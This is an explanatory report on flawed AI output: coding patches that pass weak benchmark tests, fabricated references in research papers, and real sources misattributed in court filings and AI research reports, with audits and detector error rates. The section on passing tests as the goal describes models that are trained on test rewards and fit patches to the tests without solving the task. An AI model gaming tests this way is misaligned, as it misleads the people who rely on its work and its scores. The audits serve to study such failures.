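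Repairing Python programs had a similar effect. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave faulty programs and Pyright's warnings to another model, o3-mini, and asked it to fix them. On one benchmark, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that was correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%, so the share that ran but gave wrong results rose from 29.1% to 33.4%. In most of the additional programs that ran, the repair had replaced a visible error with one that only a test could reveal.

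Invented functions are among the harder compiler errors to repair. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) reports that when a program had called an undeclared function, feedback led to code that passed every test in only 7.9% of cases. The figure was between 12.4% and 15.4% for six of the ten error types in the study. Adding a missing import takes one line, but replacing an invented function may mean rewriting the code around it.

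### Wrong code that passes its tests

Tests check only the inputs that someone thought to include. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave an early demonstration using HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems. It introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates additional tests automatically. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 81-fold, and pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

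Later audits have focused on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from 12 Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a *patch*, a set of changes that solves it. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the human developers' solution. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

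Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the human developers had changed when they solved the problem. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They then generated tests to compare the patches with the human solutions, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently on at least one input. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the tools' scores by a little over 6 percentage points.

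One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Under a particular setting, SymPy rejected ordinary coordinates with a message that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The human developers corrected the faulty check, but the tool's patch skipped it whenever that setting was on. The false message disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted coordinates that were imaginary.

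Estimates of how many tasks have weak tests depend on how thoroughly auditors check. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both input lists had gaps, so it passed a patch that failed when only one did. The benchmark's software had also misread some test results because it could not handle log entries that ran over two lines. Correcting this brought the number of wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified to 169.

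A more aggressive search, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found weak tests in half of the tasks. The researchers first wrote tests for code that a patch affected but the existing tests did not run. A language model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and the researchers generated tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

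In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that left out the conversion to text and would fail if the password were stored as a number. Whether a fix must handle numeric passwords is partly a matter of judgment, and stricter tests can reject reasonable solutions. The researchers found that their own new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the human solution, and they corrected those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original total.

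Existing benchmarks contain overly strict tests too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the 731 public tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro. AI agents and researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken in one review, and experienced software engineers judged 34.1% to be broken in the other. Some tests required details missing from the task description, so they rejected working code. Others covered too little of the requested feature and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. A score on such a benchmark is therefore affected by both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions, and these errors may not cancel out.

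### What maintainers accept

A correct patch can still be unsuitable for a project, for example because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in human review (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

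To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

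Rejection did not always mean that the code was wrong. The maintainers said they rejected some patches mainly for poor code quality, and others because they failed to solve the problem or broke something else. Unlike in normal work, models had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's earlier comparison does not show whether the gap has changed, because it covered only 18 tasks and one model, involved much larger code changes, and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

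Maintainers also merge changes that do not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Of 30 merged patches that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 produced no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the merged tests also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence that the change had achieved anything. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of cases.

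### When passing the tests becomes the goal

Developers also use test results as rewards in training, so a patch can earn the full reward by solving only the part of the problem that the tests cover. Models trained this way sometimes pass the tests without doing the task.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed their new ones. They classified 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that training on test results encourages such shallow solutions. This is plausible, but the patches alone can't confirm it, because a model could produce the same code by attempting the full task and falling short. The 19.78% of patches that the new tests rejected therefore includes ordinary mistakes as well as any solutions fitted to the original tests.

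The researchers propose using their stronger tests in training as well. That would remove the reward for many incomplete fixes, provided the tests did not also penalise correct solutions that differed from the human one.

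## Fabricated references in scientific papers

A paper reads the same whether or not the works in its reference list exist, so an invented reference is discovered only if someone looks for the work. An invented package or function, by contrast, usually stops a program eventually.

GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked the references in 4,841 of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its program flagged references it could not find, and its staff confirmed 100 fabrications in 53 papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Samar Ansari sorted the 100 fabrications by their most obvious fault.

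| Main fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", by John Smith and Jane Doe, in a real engineering journal |
| Partly corrupted | 27 | A real paper on machine reasoning, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Real identifier for another work | 4 | An invented machine-learning paper with the number of a different paper on arXiv, an online archive of preprints |
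| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title | 1 | A nonexistent article on a subject that the apparent author does write about |

These categories overlap, since most wholly invented references also have plausible titles. Ansari therefore recorded a secondary fault for each reference, which was a plausible title in 63 cases and an identifier that led to another work in 29. Altogether, a third of the references had a working identifier for the wrong paper. The coding procedure assigned two faults to each reference, so Ansari's emphasis on every reference having at least two carries little weight.

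The share of wholly invented references varies between fields. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the study of computing-education papers, 13 of 30 confirmed fabrications matched no publication. The other 17 paired a real title with at least some invented author names.

### Why readers accept them

Ansari suggests that busy reviewers take shortcuts, checking whether the title suits the topic, whether the link works, and whether the names are familiar. Fabricated references often pass more than one of these checks.

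The shortcuts work fairly well on references that people write themselves. Someone who can give a paper's authors, journal, year and page numbers has almost certainly seen the paper or copied the details from somewhere, so each detail is evidence that the paper exists. A language model can generate all of these details from general patterns, without a source, so a reference with five plausible details is then hardly more trustworthy than one with two.

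Links and identifiers can make fabricated references look real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes early research in which 18% of fabricated references had links, compared with 5% of real ones. In another early test, ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, and the identifiers belonged to unrelated papers.

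Careful authors can miss a fabricated reference too. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz knew that such tools invent things and checked the references, but a journal editor still found one that the chatbot had made up.

Many readers probably never check references. The name "Firstname Lastname" reached the published proceedings, although anyone who read that line of the reference list would have seen the error. *GhostCite* (2026) analysed 94 responses to a survey of researchers and reports that 41.5% copied ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 44.4% took no action when they came across a suspicious reference.

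Most affected papers also contain few fabricated references. Of the 53 affected NeurIPS papers, 49 had only one or two. If a list of 50 references contains one fabrication, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common fabricated references are across the sciences. The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives, covering 2020 to 2025. Three of the archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for journal review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, of which the researchers sampled 10%.

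They checked only whether each title existed. A program extracted the titles and searched for them in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly work. This left 4.9% of references without a match. Many of these were not academic works, so the researchers used a language model to exclude them, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. The model also corrected titles that the program had extracted badly, and a second search reduced the share to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

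About 1.7 million of the 111 million references (1.54%) had no match, including some in papers written before ChatGPT existed. Ordinary causes of a missing match include formatting faults and real works that no database lists. The researchers therefore estimated the overall rate of fabrication instead of judging individual references. They used the unmatched rate up to late 2022, which had been fairly stable, as the baseline for ordinary errors and subtracted it from later rates. For example, if 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% had none in a later month, the estimated fabrication rate for that month would be 0.4%.

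| Archive | Main fields | Papers | References, millions | Fabricated in August 2025, % | Fabricated in August 2025, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 1,465,145 | 44.1 | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 21.2 | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 26.8 | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 374,807 | 19.2 | 0.27 | 8,140 |

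The last column for PubMed Central evidently covers the whole archive, not just the sample. If the trends through August continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors stayed equally common. If researchers had started citing more sources outside the databases, the method would count the increase as fabrication. There is separate evidence that language models are responsible for much of the rise. arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

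Other features of the method make the estimate too low. A title search misses references that combine a real title with invented authors, like the 17 in the computing-education study. The Google Scholar step also accepted any title that several papers had cited, so it could miss a fabrication that had spread from paper to paper.

Most affected papers had only a small proportion of unmatched references, so a few careless authors cannot account for the increase. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. Real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

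Existing safeguards removed few of the fabricated references. The researchers examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, the fabrication rate was 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation, which does not include a systematic check of reference lists. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references.

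### How far the estimates differ

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit of PubMed Central that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. The audit covered 97.1 million references that had either a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each work. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title was absent from the major databases. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. The proportion of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

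The two audits show the same direction of change but differ in scale. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample average 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% implies about 1,390 fabrications per 10,000 papers. According to the librarian Tay, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025, about one twenty-seventh as many. Part of the gap must come from the *Lancet* audit checking only references with identifiers, which meant it could not detect invented references without them. The estimate based on subtraction may also include some ordinary errors.

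Studies of conferences, where researchers can check suspicious references by hand, show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. It confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). These are minimum figures, because the study checked only references that appeared to cite arXiv or a conference in the ACL family.

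In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked papers from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 and 2025 for references whose title did not exist at the place cited. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 pointed to real papers under reworded titles, and the researchers could find no work matching the rest. At the largest computing-education conference, confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

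*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a scan of accepted papers from four conferences on machine learning and computer security. The scan counted a reference as fabricated only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong, so a wrong year or conference did not count. Even so, about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security had at least two likely fabrications. The scan cost about $0.04 per paper at one conference.

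GPTZero had found at least one fabrication in only about 1% of the NeurIPS papers it scanned that year. Its staff confirmed each case, so 1% is closer to a minimum. The higher figure counts likely fabrications, and its accuracy depends on how often the program wrongly flags real references.

Newer models may eventually reverse the trend. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were wholly invented. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some models still do. Such improvements take time to show up in published papers. Topaz told 林 that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days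 from submission to publication. The audits end in early 2026 at the latest, so they may not yet show the effect of newer models.

### Checking one reference

A *resolver* takes an identifier or a reference and returns the work it points to, if there is one. Most automated checks use several resolvers and compare the details in the reference with those of the work returned.

Take the reference from the computing-education study that credits three prominent scholars with a paper they did not write. It gives a title that begins "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a 2023 conference and a DOI. A thorough check would have five steps:

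1. **Parse the reference.** A program splits the text into authors, title, conference, year and DOI.
2. **Look up the identifier.** The program sends the DOI to a resolver, which returns the publisher's record. The DOI in this reference is correct, so a program that tested only whether the link worked would accept it.
3. **Compare the title and authors.** The title matches the record, but none of the three names does. The program flags the reference.
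4. **Search again.** The program looks for the title and authors in other databases, in case the first record is faulty or the scholars wrote another paper with the same title. It finds no such paper.
5. **Ask a person.** Someone opens the paper on the publisher's site and confirms that other people wrote it.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for checking dissertations and advises examiners to follow a failed check with manual review, never automatic rejection.

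Programs have to allow for small differences between titles, since authors mistype them and databases shorten them. Sakai and colleagues scored each pair of titles as 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and n is the length of the longer title. They accepted a match at 0.9 or above, so an 80-character title could differ by up to eight characters. A higher threshold would flag more misprints, while a lower one would accept more invented titles that resemble real ones.

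A search can return an entry for a work that does not exist. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a supposed ACL 2024 paper that no one had published, and at least one other paper had cited it. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from reference lists, so a fabricated reference in one paper can later make the same reference in another look real. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had increased steeply since 2024.

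Fabricated references can also spread without a database. Ansari traced one in a NeurIPS paper to an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected the error. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the error from its training data, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it by hand.

Someone can create a paper to match a fabricated reference, much as an attacker can register an invented package name. Bienz and colleagues found a cited paper that was not in the publication named in the reference but was on ResearchGate, where anyone can post papers. It consisted partly of bullet points, had empty figures, and was uploaded on the day of the submission deadline for the conference paper that cited it.

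A resolver also can't tell whether a real work supports the claim that an author attaches to it.

### False alarms

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that a check for fabricated references can wrongly flag real ones. In the first version of the study, İlter reported that 17.0% of references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and interpreted this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter then repeated the audit and found that none of the 939 references behind that figure was fabricated.

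The original program read the references from PDF files. Its rule for recognising DOIs also captured text that followed them, so the program looked up identifiers that did not exist. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. For the new audit, İlter read each reference list from the paper's source files, searched four services for the references, and checked by hand any that remained unresolved or only partly matched. İlter never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist.

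This time 13 of 9,012 references were fabricated, or 0.14%, which is less than a hundredth of the original figure. Nine of the 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those nine also had the real work's correct arXiv identifier. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. The first audit had therefore raised hundreds of false alarms and missed every real fabrication.

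Databases also contain errors. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the records of the ACM, a large publisher of computing research. In 229 cases the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. For example, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variations, and 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many different ways. The study listed 464 suspicious references from this search and a second one, and confirmed 30 of them as fabricated.

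Ready-made tools for checking references make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were correct and 33 had problems ranging from wrong venues to works that could not be found. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their scan, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 problems. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, also flagged nearly half of the legitimate references in one test, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

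### What a flag means when fabrications are rare

Fabricated references are so uncommon that even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. Let p be the share of references that are fabricated, s the share of fabrications that a check flags, and f the share of real references that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged reference is fabricated is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

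Suppose the papers at a conference contain 10,000 references, 30 of them fabricated (0.3%), and a check flags 27 of the 30. The table shows the results at three false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate, % | False alarms | All flags | Flags that are correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,985 | 5,012 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 127 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 37 | 73 |

If 0.3% of references are fabricated and a check wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, about four out of five of its flags will be wrong. This problem is harder to see in tests on small collections, where a much larger share of the references are fabricated. In Badalova and Mayr's test, about a third of the references had problems, and 47% of RefChecker's flags were correct. With the same error rates, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct if only 0.3% of references were fabricated.

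These error rates may not apply to Russinovich and colleagues' scan, which ignored minor discrepancies and searched the web again for unresolved references. But even much lower rates would matter. If every paper had 50 references and a program wrongly flagged 0.7% of them at random, about 5% of papers would have two or more flags without containing a fabrication, which is the proportion Russinovich and colleagues reported for NeurIPS. False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the result, however, because they also saw increases at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, and a constant false alarm rate would not produce an increase.

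Sakai and colleagues' figures show the effect in practice. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, and only 295, or 10%, contained a confirmed fabrication. Papers with several flags were much more likely to contain one:

| Flags in the paper | Papers | Confirmed | Confirmed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 40.7 |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 76.6 |

An organiser who examined only papers with at least four flags would read 77, and about three quarters of them would contain a fabrication. But the organiser would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers, because most of them had only one or two flags.

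### What conferences and archives do

Conference organisers have begun to run automated checks. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had hired GPTZero to check submissions. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), both ICLR and NeurIPS used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers.

Penalties have become harsher too. In a statement about its 2026 conference, ACL said final checks had found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. An automated system had flagged the references, and senior organisers had confirmed each one. The organisers withdrew the papers' acceptance, even though some authors had probably made travel plans. According to a later update, the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

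The preprint archive arXiv now suspends authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. This evidence can include references to nonexistent papers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

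Sakai and colleagues had argued against immediate penalties because an author may have copied a fabricated entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model, and the rest of the paper may be sound. ACL's organisers held that authors must confirm that every work they cite exists, wherever the reference came from. The two groups disagree mainly about punishment, since Sakai and colleagues also think that authors should consult the original works.

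Disclosure rules have done little so far. All four supercomputing conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to declare any use of generative AI, but no paper declared using it for references.

At $0.04 per paper, an automated scan of all 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost about $212. The manual checks would take far more work. Bienz and colleagues' own program, which accepts only exact matches, typically leaves five to ten references per paper for a person to look up, or 26,000 to 53,000 for a conference of that size. An author who ran the same program before submitting would typically have only five to ten references to check.

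## Real sources cited for things they do not say

A reference can have the right title, authors and identifier and still be wrong, because the work doesn't contain what the writer attributes to it. Such a reference passes a check that the work exists but fails a check that it supports the claim. Some writers put quotation marks around words that aren't in the source, and others describe a finding or ruling that it doesn't contain.

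People made these errors long before language models did. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents software for checking scientific papers, Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies found an error rate of 14.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.5% to 18.6%. Most of the errors were serious, meaning that the source contradicted the claim, failed to substantiate it or was unrelated to it.

### Court filings

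Some of the best-documented examples come from courts, because the other side has a reason to look up the earlier decisions a lawyer cites, and judges often issue public orders describing the faults they find.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

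Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. Each entry lists the types of error:

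| Category | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The cited decision does not exist | *Mata v. Avianca*: 10 |
| False quotes | The quoted words are not in the source | *LaRoche v. Sterett* (Vermont, 2025): 1 |
| Misrepresented | The decision exists but does not support the stated point | *Matter of Matos* (New York, 2025): 3 |

Charlotin lists no invented decisions for the Vermont and New York cases, so looking up the case names would not have revealed the errors. The New York court still publicly censured the lawyer.

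Reading a brief carefully may not reveal these errors either. In a patent case in the federal District of Kansas, a lawyer read two drafts in full on the day they were due and understood the arguments, but did not check the quotations or citations because none stood out. Looking up the case may also give false reassurance. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a misrepresented case will pass a search in KeyCite, a citation-checking service, and that a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

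Opposing lawyers don't always report every citation error. In a case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge found eight authorities in one motion that were misquoted, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not support the point they were cited for. The opposing lawyers flagged only one false quotation in their response, though they may have noticed other errors.

### An error that survived its correction

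*Leiske v. Kidd* was a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over paying legal fees in advance. On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief revised with the help of an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, false quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day.

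In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the judge, Lori Will, wrote that the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have financial interests aligned with the organisations they serve. Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Both subjects involve managers and money, so the citation could look reasonable to someone who had only skimmed the case.

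The defendants' lawyers objected again. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments, and that the other side should have discussed the problem privately first. *Perconti* was real, but it did not support the argument. Will wrote that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer had given a court false citations. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law supports its arguments, and cannot delegate the duty to check them to a paralegal or a program.

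In November Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, according to Brinsa in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense the arguments. The lawyer did not verify the citations before filing, though a junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked them. The firm avoided a penalty because it had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs still won the fee dispute.

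### What search changes

A model that can search the web can copy a reference from a real page, so it should be less likely to invent one. Google DeepMind's researchers observed this effect while building Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model without search often invented papers, including a 2013 article on knots with a volume and page numbers.

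Internet access alone was not enough, and the model produced substantially fewer references with fictitious titles or authors only after extensive training in using search and web browsing. Feng and colleagues give no counts, so the size of this reduction is unknown. The remaining errors were subtler. In one answer, the model cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that, for almost all whole numbers, every prime factor beyond a certain point is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. The paper exists but does not contain this result.

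Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured whether sources supported the claims citing them separately from whether the sources existed. They gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions, and asked for reports with links to sources. A program matched each sentence to the pages it cited. The researchers then tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts to calibrate the test of support.

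| Model | Link works, % | Page on topic, % | Page supports claim, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Every link from GPT-5.4 worked and nearly all led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claims they were cited for. A reader who clicked a few links and glanced at the headings would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

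The method may understate support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any the citation was not meant to cover. Support was much higher in an older benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The two studies used different questions and judges, so neither gives a general rate for AI-written reports.

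Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their tools, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts when they had to combine many sources.

### Checking support

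A support check begins once the reader has confirmed that the work exists:

1. Open the work and locate the passage on which the claim depends.
2. Compare any quotation with the passage word for word, then read the surrounding text. A judge may be quoting an argument in order to reject it.
3. Compare the scope and conditions of the claim with those of the source, such as the people or systems studied, the measure used and the degree of certainty.
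4. Decide whether the passage is strong enough to support the claim. For example, a court's passing remark usually carries less weight than its ruling.

Onweller and colleagues' own results show why the third step matters. Here are four sentences that someone might write about them:

| Sentence | What the researchers found | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 94% of links from leading commercial models worked." | The range was 94.1% to 100% | Yes |
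| "Up to 61% of those models' claims were false." | The cited page did not support up to 61% of claims, but some of these may have been true | No |
| "Support fell by 42% with more searching." | It fell by an average of 42 percentage points, which is a relative fall of about 53% | No |
| "More searching makes language models cite less accurately." | This happened in the two models tested | Too broad |

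The third sentence closely follows the paper's abstract, which gives the fall as "approximately 42%", so comparing the two word for word would not reveal the mistake. Only the detailed results reveal it, because the falls of 62 and 22 points average 42 points rather than 42%.

An ordinary program can reliably check a quotation against a clean copy of its source, although line breaks, omissions and scanning errors can cause false alarms. Search software can often find the relevant passage if the full text is available.

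Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is harder to automate. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this task scored 80% on macro-F1, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally. Newer models may do better. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small specialised models can match large ones at a fraction of the cost, but they still make errors.

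Suppose a document has 1,000 citations and 145 of them misstate their source, which matches Mogull's rate. A checker that correctly judges 80% of accurate citations and 80% of inaccurate ones will flag 116 of the 145 errors, but also 171 accurate citations. About 40% of its flags will be right, and it will miss 29 errors. Flags for fabricated references are often less reliable because fabrications are much rarer.

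Asking a chatbot to check or correct citations is a poor substitute for reading the sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026) describes a lawyer who wrote a brief with one chatbot and asked another to verify the citations. The brief still contained hallucinations, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a law clerk found false quotations in a draft and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them. The lawyer filed the result without reviewing it, and the judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

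Checking whether a source supports a claim sometimes takes a specialist. A program can search Galambos's paper for the formula that Aletheia gave, but the paper could express the same result in other notation or derive it from a more general theorem. Ruling that out takes someone who knows enough number theory. In law, a specialist may have to decide whether a principle from one kind of dispute applies to another.

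Few scientific papers have their sources checked this way before publication. In *GhostCite*'s survey, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. Unlike an opposing lawyer, a reviewer gains little from finding a misrepresented source.

### Whether misattribution is rising

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "now often" takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, though it gave no figures. Such errors also occurred at the start, since Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven misrepresentations of case law alongside the ten fabrications.

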